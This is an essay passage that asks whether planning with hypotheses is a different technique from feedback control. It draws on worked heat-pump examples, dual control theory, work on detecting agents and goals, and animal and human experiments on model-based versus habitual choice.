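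The detail about looking away is the best part of the case. A system that aimed only at an accurate picture of itself would have no reason to avoid evidence, but a controller would, because it can reduce an error by interfering with its own sensor, much as the candle accidentally interfered with the thermostat's. Otherwise the proposal is speculative, and Ngo calls it abstract musing. One reader asked where identities come from and what makes one preferable to another. The reply was that new identities fit earlier ones, and that the chain ends in whatever brought neurochemical rewards in the past. Powers similarly held that heredity and slow adaptation supply the set points at the top of his hierarchy.

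Suppose Ngo is right, and the student is deciding between law and medicine in order to remain the sort of person his family admires. The identity loop can detect that he falls short of that today, but it has no error signal for the lawyer or doctor he might become, because he is neither yet. He has to imagine himself in each career and ask how well he would like the person he'd be before the loop has anything to compare.

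## The case that choosing by hypotheses is a different technique

People who think that choosing by hypotheses is a different technique start from the fact that a student torn between law and medicine will live only one of those lives, and will get feedback only on that one. A feedback controller follows a single path and corrects the errors it meets, whereas an agent that uses hypotheses compares several paths, most of which it never takes. Defenders of this view can accept that engineers get from a heater to a planner in small steps, as long as one of those steps adds an operation that was missing before.

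### A heater that may work backwards

Suppose the heater is a heat pump, which can cool a room as well as warm it, and the electrician may have connected its valve the wrong way round. The room is at 18 degrees, the set point is 20, and for simplicity the walls lose no heat. At each step a device sends the command "warm" or "cool", and the room's temperature changes by one degree. If the wiring is reversed, "warm" cools the room and "cool" warms it.

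A fixed controller sends "warm" whenever the room is below 20 degrees. If the wiring is reversed, the room cools from 18 to 15 while the controller keeps sending "warm". A proportional controller does worse, because it pushes harder in the wrong direction as the error grows. Integral action adds to the push for as long as the error lasts.

A hypothesis-using agent could start by giving a probability of 0.9 to "the valve heats by 1 degree a step" and 0.1 to "it cools by 1". Its thermometer is unreliable, so each measured change differs from the true one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 degree. If x is the measured change after a "warm" command, the agent updates the odds on normal wiring like this:

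new odds = old odds × e^(2x)

The factor e^(2x) is the probability of the reading under normal wiring divided by its probability under reversed wiring, when the noise follows a bell curve. Suppose the wiring is in fact reversed and the thermometer twice shows a change of −1:

| Measured changes so far | Odds on normal wiring | Belief in normal wiring | Expected effect of "warm" | Next command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
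| None | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | +0.80 | Warm |
| −1 | 1.22 to 1 | 0.55 | +0.10 | Warm |
| −1, −1 | 0.16 to 1 | 0.14 | −0.72 | Cool |

By then the room has fallen to 16 degrees, and the "cool" command brings it back to 20 in four steps. Real readings would be noisier, so with reversed wiring the agent would still favour normal wiring about 25 per cent of the time after two readings and about 7 per cent of the time after four.

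Some controllers also recover from reversed wiring without using hypotheses, so recovery alone is weak evidence of a separate technique. The argument depends on how the agent recovers. The fixed controller treats a change of −1 only as an increase in error. The agent also treats it as evidence about the valve, which it uses to predict what "cool" will do before it has ever sent that command.

### Selection and control

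Abram Demski drew a distinction of this kind in 2019, in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process generates candidates, scores them and outputs the best one it has found. His main example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly constructs a possible solution and gets a score for it. It can try thousands of terrible solutions without harm, because only the final one matters. A control process is more like a heat-seeking missile. Each turn affects where the missile can go next, and it can't go back and try a different one. To judge how well it steered, we have to compare its flight with flights it didn't make, and decide which of those to count.

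Demski then compares several cases. A bottle cap keeps water in very reliably but has no real sensors or actuators, while a thermostat has both. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat. It achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, though nobody can point to a target stored inside it. A guided missile may also contain a simple model that tracks its target. Demski guesses that it calculates its course from a formula instead of comparing courses, though he isn't sure about real missiles. A chess program is a controller too, since it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by examining many that it will never play, so it contains a selection process. He notes that putting a selection process inside a controller is the best way anyone knows to make it very powerful.

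The missile is the most useful of these cases because it separates having a model from comparing options. If Demski's guess is right, a missile can keep track of an aircraft that has gone behind a cloud without ever considering more than one course. The Smith predictor likewise had a simulation of the room but no alternative commands to try in it. Demski thinks things start to look like agents somewhere before the chess program, so he doesn't equate agency with internal search.

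He tries three ways of making the distinction exact, and finds a counterexample to each. One is perfect feedback. A selection process can find out exactly how good an option is, while a controller learns the full result of a choice only when it is too late to change it. But many search algorithms use rough scores. A chess program can't calculate the true value of a move, so it estimates it by searching for good replies and good answers to those. A thermostat with a flawless sensor would also still be a controller, not a selection process.

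Perhaps it matters whether one choice affects the next, though the multi-armed bandit is a counterexample. In simulated annealing, trying one candidate leaves the others as good as they were, whereas a missile that turns left can no longer reach some places it could have reached by turning right. The multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds. Pulling a lever doesn't change the machines, but Demski still regards this as a control problem because the gambler keeps the gains and losses from every pull and so can't treat any of them as a mere experiment.

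This suggests his preferred criterion, which is that only the final result counts in selection, while every result along the way counts in control. Natural selection doesn't fit this criterion. It is plainly a selection process, but it has no trial period in which results don't count, because every organism lives or dies with the design it has.

Demski ends with a more general doubt, that "selection" and "control" may be types of analysis instead of types of object. If we look at a selection process from outside and ask how well its one output does in the real world, we are treating it as a controller. We can also treat a controller as a selection process, by looking inside it for beliefs, goals and plans, or by working out what they would be if it had any. He says he is still somewhat confused.

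The doubt seems fair for categories as broad as his, but it weakens the narrower claim about hypotheses less. However we analyse a chess program, it will still have examined positions that never appeared on the board, and a programmer could count them. If we analyse a thermostat as though it were choosing between heating and waiting, we still won't find any part of the device that works out the result of waiting.

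### Searching the map and searching the world

John Wentworth draws the line in a slightly different place. In *search in territory vs search in map*, he distinguishes systems that compare options in a model, such as a route planner, from those that work on the world directly, such as a thermostat or water running downhill.

His example is choosing the heaviest rock in a pile that doesn't exceed a reference weight. With a balance, we can take each rock in turn, throw it away if it is heavier than the reference, and otherwise keep it if it is heavier than the best rock so far. Or we can weigh all the rocks first, enter their masses in a spreadsheet, and go down the column applying the same rules. With the second method, we still have to find the chosen rock afterward, which may be hard if the rocks aren't labelled.

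Searching a map and searching the world can use the same algorithm, which complicates the case for a separate technique. The novelty must therefore lie in having the map and being able to work on it without changing the world.

The spreadsheet is useful because we can make it before we know what we will want, and then use it to find the heaviest rock or a set of rocks with a given total weight. Wentworth compares it to a capital investment. But it can also fail in more ways, because the scale may drift or someone may mistype a figure, whereas the balance method needs only a working balance. This is one reason feedback controllers often do well even when engineers understand the process poorly. As one reader pointed out, we also have to guess in advance what to record, and a column of masses won't help if we later need to find the most beautiful rock.

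Other readers doubted that the distinction was real. One objected that the information exists in both cases and only its location differs, and that a map is itself a physical part of the world. Another thought that searching a map differs from searching the world only in degree, since both turn information from one form into another.

A map is a physical thing, but its location matters more for some choices than for others. A balance can compare any two rocks because all the rocks exist at once. Tonight with frost and tonight without frost do not both exist, so nothing in the world can compare them directly in that way. Wentworth makes the general point that "counterfactuals always live in a model". The closest a search of the world could come is to preheat on some nights, wait on others and see what happens. That works, but it means paying to repair burst pipes.

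### Trying things out in the head

Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, bases an account of minds on the danger of such experiments. Darwinian creatures, on the ground floor of what he calls the Tower of Generate-and-Test, improve in design only because the worse designs die out. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat the ones that bring a reward. Dennett remarks that this ability is a good one to have, provided that an early mistake doesn't kill the creature. Popperian creatures reject the worst options before trying any of them, which "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead", a phrase Dennett borrows from the philosopher Karl Popper.

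Dennett argues that a Popperian creature, which rejects some possible actions before trying them, needs an inner environment that usually favours the same actions as the real world would. This inner environment must contain a lot of information about the outer world, because nothing else could make the early rejections worth having. He warns against picturing it as a replica, with a little stove in the head hot enough to burn a little finger. There must also be an ordinary explanation of how the information got there and how it affects the choice. His argument is good support for the claim that using hypotheses requires a component that learning by trial and error does not need.

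But the tower also supports the view that the difference is one of degree. *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) describes it as a series of transitions between ways of realising one Darwinian pattern that differ in scale and sophistication. On every floor, something produces variants and something else picks among them. Twenty years before the tower, *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (Dennett, 1974) began with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that invention takes two, one to make up combinations and the other to choose. So a Popperian creature does much the same thing as a Skinnerian one, but in its head instead of in the world, and the example of the rocks led to the same result.

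Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that some problems are "representation-hungry", though they granted that a simulated insect, for example, might manage without representations. These problems are of two kinds. Some involve things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, such as next year's holiday or a frost that may not come. Others require the same response to things that have little in common physically. For example, the valuable items in a burning house may include a painting, a passport and a hard drive, and no simple sensor could pick them out.

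Later critics have denied that this shows representations to be necessary. Someone who crosses the road to avoid a dog that bit her last year is responding to an absent event, but the bite may simply have changed her reflexes. This reply works for things that have left a trace. Frost has burst pipes before, so a creature that has lived through enough winters could respond to a forecast by habit. The argument for representations is stronger when the situation is new. If the owner drains half the pipes for the first time, preheating becomes a waste of money, and no one can have formed a habit of skipping it in that situation.

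Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) try to locate the boundary more exactly in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*. They describe three imaginary creatures loosely based on the bacterium *E. coli*. The simplest swims straight while its food supply improves and tumbles in a random new direction when the supply gets worse. It keeps no record of where it has been, so a chance dip in its readings can make it tumble out of a rich patch.

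The next creature has an internal clock. Its surroundings become colder and thicker at night, so swimming takes more energy, and over time it learns to do its energy-intensive chemistry by day. It starts to slow down before the evening cold arrives. On an unusually cold morning it still starts at the normal hour, which wastes some energy but keeps it from reacting to every fluctuation. The oscillator that cancelled the daily swing in outdoor temperature was a device of this type. Both anticipate only what has happened regularly, and if someone moved this creature from a European winter to an Australasian summer, it would take a long time to readjust.

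Only the last creature can work out what it would sense if it behaved in a certain way under conditions that may not hold. Suppose sunlight dries up its food. The creature can compare tumbling in a sunny world with tumbling in a shady one, judge which world is more like its own, and stay in the shade if it judges that its world is sunny. Corcoran and colleagues propose that cognition begins with this ability to detach from the present and consider alternatives to it.

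In their theory, all three creatures reduce uncertainty to stay alive, and they admit that the differences between the creatures might therefore look superficial. They also accept that the ability to imagine alternatives comes in degrees, from very poor versions up to the human one. They concede that a single scale would be the better picture if sophisticated thought turns out simply to emerge as the clock-like systems gain power and layers. Their criterion is still useful because it concerns how a creature works, whatever its species. They would count even E. coli as cognitive if an experiment showed it gathering information in order to plan where to swim.

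### Acting in order to find out

Gathering information on purpose is perhaps the best evidence for a separate technique, and control engineers have a theory of it. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that a controller of a poorly understood system must both steer the system and learn how it works, which he called dual control. *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) equates dual control with the problem now called exploration and exploitation, which a gambler faces when choosing between slot machines.

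In the house with the heat pump, suppose the room is at exactly 20 degrees and the agent assigns a probability of 0.55 to the wiring being normal. A severe frost is certain tonight. At midnight the agent must make a final choice between "warm" and "cool", and the wrong choice will burst the pipes, a loss of 10. If it does nothing until then, it will choose "warm" with a 0.45 chance of being wrong, so its expected loss is 4.5. It could instead run the heat pump for one step now and read the thermometer. The reading may be misleading, but on average the test lowers the agent's chance of choosing wrongly to about 0.16 and its expected loss to 1.6. The test is therefore worth running if the loss from running it is less than 2.9.

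If the agent's belief were 0.9, the same test would reduce the expected loss only from 1.0 to 0.7. If the electricity wasted by the test counts as a loss of 0.5, the agent should run the test only in the first case. Nothing in a plain feedback controller would lead it to run the test in either case, because the room is at its set point and the test would create an error.

The two jobs can also interfere with each other. Suppose the heat pump can now run at any strength u, which changes the room's temperature by u degrees in one direction or the other, and the room is 2 degrees too cold. The simplest approach, certainty equivalence, treats the average estimate as the truth. At a belief of 0.9, one unit of "warm" raises the temperature by 0.8 degrees on average, so this approach uses 2/0.8, or 2.5 units. At a belief of 0.55, the average is only 0.1 degrees, so it uses 20 units, which would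 make the room 20 degrees hotter or colder.

A more careful agent takes the uncertainty into account. If its belief in normal wiring is p, it can minimise the expected square of the remaining error:

p × (2 − u)² + (1 − p) × (2 + u)²

The best choice is u = 2 × (2p − 1), which is 1.6 units at a belief of 0.9 and 0.2 units at 0.55. At 0.5 it is zero, so the agent leaves the heat pump off, the room's temperature doesn't change, and the thermometer gives no information about the wiring. The agent's belief stays at 0.5, so it leaves the heat pump off at every later step too. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the same trap for a system with a single unknown constant, where a controller that is merely cautious may never learn or act, however large the error.

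To escape, the agent has to look at least two steps ahead and work out what it would believe, and then do, after each possible reading. In *Caution and probing in stochastic control* (1972), Jacobs and Patchell called the reduction in strength "caution" and the extra action taken to learn "probing". Probing is hard to calculate. Even for the system with one unknown constant and only two steps, the 2015 paper had to find the best action by sampling possible values of the constant and the noise.

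A probing agent therefore uses hypotheses about its own future beliefs as well as about the world, and nothing in a thermostat resembles that. However, there is a large class of control problems in which an agent gains nothing by probing. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts a theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse, who held that, for linear systems with squared costs, certainty equivalence gives the best possible control if and only if the controller's actions don't affect how uncertain its later estimates will be. The heater with a Kalman filter was such a case. Turning up the heat didn't make its thermometer any more informative, so it could ignore the spread of its estimate and use the average. Derpich and Yüksel later found a counterexample to half of the theorem, in which certainty equivalence is still best although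 the actions do affect the uncertainty.

A cruder device could also learn about the wiring by making a small random change to its commands every evening, but it would run this test just as often when nothing depended on the result.

### Is the inner search just another controlled process?

Demski points out that deciding which option to examine next, and when to stop, is itself a control problem for a planner. Each evaluation uses computing time that the search can't get back, so a good search algorithm has to steer towards the answer much as a missile steers towards an aircraft. Some algorithms even build a model of which options tend to score well. When each evaluation is expensive, it can be worth running a further search through that model to choose the next option to test. A selection process can therefore contain a control process that contains another selection process. A gradualist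 could conclude that every level is a form of control.

We can strengthen the objection by building a planner from a thermostat. Suppose the room is at 16 degrees, the target is 20, and the room will lose 1.6 degrees over the next hour. With v degrees of heating, it will end the hour at 14.4 + v. A device could start with v = 0, simulate the hour, find an error of 5.6 degrees and raise v by half of that. The next three simulations end at 17.2, 18.6 and 19.3 degrees as the device repeats this correction, and v approaches 5.6. Each correction is ordinary feedback with a gain of 0.5. If we connected the same loop to a real heater and sensor, we would call it a controller.

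This shows that feedback can carry out a search, so planning does not require a wholly new kind of calculation. But the real room stays at 16 degrees throughout, because the device has tried out four amounts of heating without using any of them. To do that, it needs a simulated room, a way to run the loop while the heater is disconnected, and a way to pass on the result. An engineer would have to rewire the original device to add these, as with the Smith predictor. The additions are fairly modest, so the difference in kind they make is modest too.

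Planning how to plan has to end somewhere. A chess program that deliberated about how to deliberate, and about that in turn, would run out of time. At some level a process just runs, without comparing alternatives. Deliberation depends on such processes, but it can still be a different technique from them, just as a calculator can add although its individual transistors can't.

### The rule table

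The other objection is that a table could replace the agent. It would list every possible history of readings, with the agent's command for each. The table would produce the same commands as the agent without comparing or predicting anything.

If the claim is about mechanism, the table does not refute it. *Selection vs Control* quotes a definition under which a system's internal structure, not its inputs and outputs, determines whether it is an optimizer. By that standard, the agent and the table use different techniques to produce the same behaviour. Dennett points out that a child could watch a weaverbird and copy its nest blade by blade. A film of the two would seem to show the same process, but he thinks the bird follows narrow routines that evolution supplied, and that very little in the child's brain need resemble them.

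The objection is more serious for anyone who thinks hypotheses do something no other arrangement could, because in principle the table can do everything they do. But the table needs an entry for every possible history of readings, and if the thermometer gives one of 20 readings at each step, there are about ten trillion histories of ten steps. Somebody also has to calculate the entries first, as with the planner's stored formulas.

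The heat pump with the doubtful wiring is a more awkward case, because it needs almost no table. Each reading x multiplies the odds by e^(2x), so the order of the readings doesn't matter, and the agent's belief depends only on their sum (with the sign reversed for readings that follow a "cool" command). The odds start at 9 to 1 and fall below evens when the sum drops below about −1.1. An engineer could therefore build a device that keeps this running total, swaps the two commands whenever it is below about −1.1, and sends the same commands as the agent on every possible history. An integral controller already keeps a running total, so the only new part is the switch.

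A gradualist can fairly claim this as a success, since the total corresponds one-to-one with the agent's degree of belief. But the threshold of −1.1 is right only for a prior probability of 0.9 and a noise level of 1 degree. If the owner fits a worse thermometer, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the agent's threshold becomes about −4.4, while the simple device still uses −1.1 and swaps its commands on evidence that is too weak. The agent can also use its belief of 0.14 for other purposes, such as deciding whether an electrician is worth the money. An engineer could adjust the device for the noise, then for the prior, and then for the electrician's fee. The device would then contain every quantity in the agent's calculation, combined in the same way, and the two sides would have little left to disagree about.

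## What behaviour can show about how a choice was made

The heat-pump device with a running total sends the same commands as the agent that reasons about the wiring, so nobody watching could tell them apart until the owner fitted a worse thermometer and the agent allowed for it. Computer scientists and psychologists have built tests on this idea, in which they change either what an action leads to or what its outcome is worth, then check whether the chooser acts differently before it has time to learn from new successes and failures.

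A thermostat responds to only one of these two changes. Turning its dial from 20 degrees to 16 is the closest equivalent to making a warm room worth less, and the thermostat responds at once because its rule refers to the set point. But if someone reverses the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is too cold. The frost agent can adjust to either change, provided someone tells it what has changed.

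### Systems that would have acted differently

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. By going right, the mouse finds the cheese with probability

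0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and by going left, with probability 0.30. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, the two figures change places, and a mouse that knows this goes left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four.

Further changes can show what the mouse wants. Suppose its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that wants only cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, but one that likes the right-hand square for its own sake will keep adjusting. Kenton and colleagues turn such checks into an algorithm and prove that it correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One is that agents always choose optimally, which is not true of real mice. Another fails when two agents share a goal. For example, when a person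 and a robot assistant share a goal, the algorithm assigns all the decisions to a single agent.

The thermostat with the reversed heater doesn't adapt, so on this definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Kennaway's critic had made a similar argument.

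The insight is sound, but it makes agents very easy to find. Kenton and colleagues contrast agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock fails the test because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. But if a plumber had chosen the rock, she would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together pass, even though the plumber does all the adapting.

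The definition is also too generous for anyone interested in hypotheses. The mouse has to be aware of the change, but it can become aware through repeated trials, with the experimenter measuring its policy only after it has finished learning. A mouse that came to favour whichever direction had brought more cheese would pass. The heat-pump device with the running total would also pass if its policy is the command it sends at a given temperature. If its policy is the rule that links every history of readings to a command, the device fails because that rule never changes, and so does the reasoning agent whose commands it copies. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes.

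### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, rely on observation alone. An observer can describe a system as a device, by giving a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by giving a goal that it mostly pursues well. If the observer starts with even odds, then after watching for a while

probability of "agent" = G / (G + D)

where G is how probable the behaviour was on the agent description, averaged over the possible goals, and D is how probable it was on the device description, averaged over the possible rules.

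The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which still allows more than 100 trillion fixed rules.

| What the triangle did | Better description | How many times more probable it made the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million |
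| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | Agent | About 98,000 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The clumsy route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because it was longer and the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat, an example they take from Dennett, on the border between mechanism and agent, because "heat if the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. They place the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, well on the agent side. The network can play well just by reacting, without looking ahead. The agent description, "it wants to win", is still far more convenient, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers.

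This is a reasonable measure of when it helps to talk about goals, but it can't detect hypotheses. Kenton and colleagues would reach the opposite verdict on a network like AlphaGo's, since after training it no longer adapts to changes in what its moves do. They also object to the Bayesian method because a single yes-or-no choice already has such a short description that no goal could describe it more briefly. They add that, because the method considers only what a system actually does, it might classify the lucky rock as an agent.

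Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measures of goal-directedness show how well a formal model fits a system and can't reveal an objective property of it. For example, in one trial on the grid, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. If agents have to keep the same goal throughout, the device description makes this route about a trillion times more probable than the agent description does. If agents may change goals, the agent description makes the same route more probable, by an even larger factor. This doesn't contradict Orseau and colleagues, who offered a "relative definition of agency" and expected the answer to depend on the observer's assumptions.

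Much of Rajcic and Søgaard's argument concerns how hard it is to say what a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and it would run the same way in each case. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse that wants the black hole behaves like one wandering at random. When two mice watch each other, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

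They also doubt that looking inside would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that another program, given only the networks' weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks only classified points and never chose an action.

The objection is strongest against attempts to name *the* goal, and weaker against experiments that change one thing and record what happens. An experimenter can replace the cheese with another food and see whether the mouse still runs, and the result doesn't depend on a modelling framework. But inferring what went on inside the mouse requires a framework, because the experimenter has to choose which mechanisms to compare.

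### Mazes and levers

Psychologists ran experiments of this kind long before anyone formalised them. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze with fourteen choice points, once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day on. On the twelfth day, after finding food only once, the third group's errors fell to about the level of the group that had always found food.

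The rats improved too quickly for many kinds of trial-and-error learning to explain. If a rat learned the value of each turn only from the value of the next, value would spread back from the food by one turn a day and take two weeks to reach the entrance. A learner could instead credit the whole route at once, but then it would also credit the wrong turns it had made on the eleventh day. The natural explanation is that the rats had been learning the layout before it was useful to them. The evidence isn't perfectly clean, since the rats that never found food also improved a little, perhaps because they liked being taken out of the maze.

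Like the rats, Wentworth's regulator had to store information about the weather before it had any information about what was at stake. The rats were nowhere near the optimal, memory-saving regulators in his theorem, but withholding food until the eleventh day is useful to the experimenter for the same reason, because whatever a rat had stored by the tenth day couldn't have been a record of which turns led to food. Psychologists call this learning without a reward "latent learning". *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) cites it as one of the signs that behaviour involves planning with a model.

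The other sign they cite is sensitivity to devaluation. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and delivered another kind regardless of what the rats did. They then made the rats averse to one kind by following it with an injection that caused nausea. When the rats could press the lever again but received no pellets, they pressed less if the food they had worked for was the one paired with nausea. They had never received a food they disliked after pressing, so they could not have learned from experience to press less. A general dislike of the chamber could not explain the difference either, because the rats had received both foods there.

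*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that a change in the food should directly affect the rat's pressing only if the rat knows that pressing produces that food and can judge the food by its present needs. The experiment tests whether the rat combines this knowledge with that judgement.

Adams reported in 1982 that practice could remove the effect. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the food was spoiled, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Both groups had seemed to be working for food during training, just as the frost agent and the relay behave identically until someone drains the pipes.

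The behaviour alone doesn't show whether a rat that keeps pressing has lost the knowledge that pressing brings this food, or still has it and doesn't use it. Evidence from the brain helps distinguish the two. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, note that separate sets of brain regions have turned out to be necessary for responding that is sensitive to devaluation and responding that isn't. If the well-practised rat were only planning less carefully, one would expect damage to the same regions to affect both kinds of responding.

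### The two-step task

Researchers who want to relate choices to brain activity need far more data than a single devaluation provides. Daw and colleagues designed a task that works like a small devaluation experiment on every trial. A participant chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A leads to state *a* on 70 per cent of trials and to state *b* on 30 per cent, and B does the reverse. In either state, the participant makes another choice and then wins a reward or doesn't. The chances of winning drift slowly between 0.25 and 0.75, so participants always have something to learn.

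The informative trials are those on which A leads, unusually, to *b* and the participant wins. A model-free chooser goes by learned values alone, so the win raises the value of A and the chooser repeats A. A model-based chooser predicts where each action leads. It learns from the win that *b* is a good place to be, so it switches to B, which usually leads there.

To put numbers on this, suppose that *a* and *b* each have a value of 0.5 and so do the model-free chooser's A and B. Each result moves one value halfway towards 1 after a win or 0 after a loss. After a win in *b*, the planner values *b* at 0.75. The values of the two actions are then

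A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

| What happened after choosing A | Model-free values of A and B | Next choice | Model-based values of A and B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual transition to *a*, win | 0.75, 0.5 | A | 0.675, 0.575 | A |
| Usual transition to *a*, loss | 0.25, 0.5 | B | 0.325, 0.425 | B |
| Rare transition to *b*, win | 0.75, 0.5 | A | 0.575, 0.675 | B |
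| Rare transition to *b*, loss | 0.25, 0.5 | B | 0.425, 0.325 | A |

Only the rare transitions distinguish the two. People don't always take the option with the higher value, so researchers measure how often someone repeats a choice after each kind of trial, over a couple of hundred of them.

Daw and colleagues found signs of both strategies in people's choices. A signal in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to reward, also reflected both, in about the proportions that best explained the choices. They had expected the signal to follow the model-free calculation alone, so they took this as a challenge to the idea of a separate model-free learner. This seems to conflict with the evidence from brain damage, but a signal can combine the results of two separate processes.

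Planning also brought almost no benefit in this task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials and the best simple learner on 55.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) likewise reports that planning brings no gain in this design. A participant who doesn't plan here might therefore still plan when the stakes are higher.

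### Habits that imitate plans

Akam and colleagues simplified the task to make planning worthwhile. This matters for animals, for instance, which tend to give up on elaborate strategies that bring them no benefit. The usual transition now happens 80 per cent of the time, and there is no further choice in *a* or *b*. One state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, until the probabilities swap. The planner is now rewarded on 64.9 per cent of trials and the simple learner on 59.4 per cent.

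But the simple learner now also shows the planner's pattern, at least in the standard analysis. Suppose state *a* currently has the higher chance of a win, so A is the right choice. The probability of reaching the unusual state and winning there is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, after A, and 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, after B. Wins after a rare transition therefore come mostly from wrong choices. A learner tends to make wrong choices when it has no strong preference, which also makes it more likely to switch next time. The switch looks like a response to the rare transition, though the learner did not use that information. Researchers can correct for this by adding to the analysis whether each choice was right.

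The correction doesn't catch a learner that treats the previous result as a cue. Through simple reward learning, it comes to follow four rules:

- After a win in *a*, choose A.
- After a win in *b*, choose B.
- After a loss in *a*, choose B.
- After a loss in *b*, choose A.

These rules reproduce the planner's column in the table exactly, and they work whichever state is giving rewards, without predicting where an action will lead. Akam and colleagues point out that an animal with enough practice could plausibly learn them, because animals readily learn to respond to cues. The rules can still be told apart from planning by an animal's choices, because they depend only on the last trial, while a planner's choices reflect several earlier ones.

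Another of their simulated choosers is harder to tell from the planner, because it behaves very much like it and wins about as often. It assumes that either *a* or *b* is currently the good state and tracks the probability of each. If the odds start even, a win in *b* raises the probability that *b* is good to 0.8, and a second win in *b* raises it to 0.94, ignoring a small adjustment for the chance that the states have swapped. The chooser then takes A if *a* is probably good and B if *b* is.

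This chooser has rival hypotheses and revises them by the rules of probability, but it doesn't calculate what would follow from A or B, because the link from "*b* is good" to "choose B" is fixed. The task was supposed to separate choosers that have a model from choosers that don't. Here it fails to separate a chooser that uses its hypotheses to look ahead from one that doesn't. (Even a true planner needn't plan at the moment of choice. It could recalculate the value of A between trials and look up the answer later.) Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting a statistical model of each to the simulated choices. A researcher who hadn't thought of this chooser would have had no model of it to fit, so Rajcic and Søgaard's point about the observer's choice of models applies in the laboratory too.

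*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) uses a redesigned task that blocks both of these imitations. The transition probabilities sometimes reverse, so that A usually leads to *b*. After a reversal, a chooser that always chooses B after a win in *b* mostly ends up in *a*, while a planner that has noticed the reversal chooses A.

This test is an improvement, but it doesn't settle how the choice was made. A chooser could also pass it by keeping probabilities for four situations, defined by which state is good and which way the transitions run, and having a fixed response to each. Experimenters can make such explanations steadily less plausible by adding changes the subject has never met, because it is harder to explain how the subject would already have a fixed response to them. But no finite set of trials can rule out every explanation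 of this kind.

### Plans that look like habits

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a participant takes one rare transition as a sign that the task has changed, and now believes that A leads to *b* nine times in ten. If she has just won in *b*, her value for A is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.725

which is higher than the 0.675 she gives B. She repeats A, as a model-free learner would, but she has planned throughout with a mistaken model. When Akam and colleagues simulated a planner that kept revising its transition probabilities quickly, its choices similarly depended more on simply winning or losing and less on the combination that marks out a planner.

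Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that this kind of confusion has misled researchers about people. Participants given fuller instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little if any simple model-free influence. Their earlier poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), describes the instructions, which turned the task into a story about magic carpets or spaceships that gave a reason for the rare transitions. The samples were small, with 21 and 24 participants in the two versions.

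Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020) report a similar finding in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant of human model-based action*. *Active inference and the two-step task* (2022) compares several datasets and finds much more planning in the magic carpet and spaceship data than in most of the others. This supports the original analysis but isn't a new replication. People who understand the task seem mostly to plan, and the mixture in the earlier results seems to have been at least partly a mixture of right and wrong models of the task. It is unclear how far this applies to rats, which can't have the task explained to them through a story.

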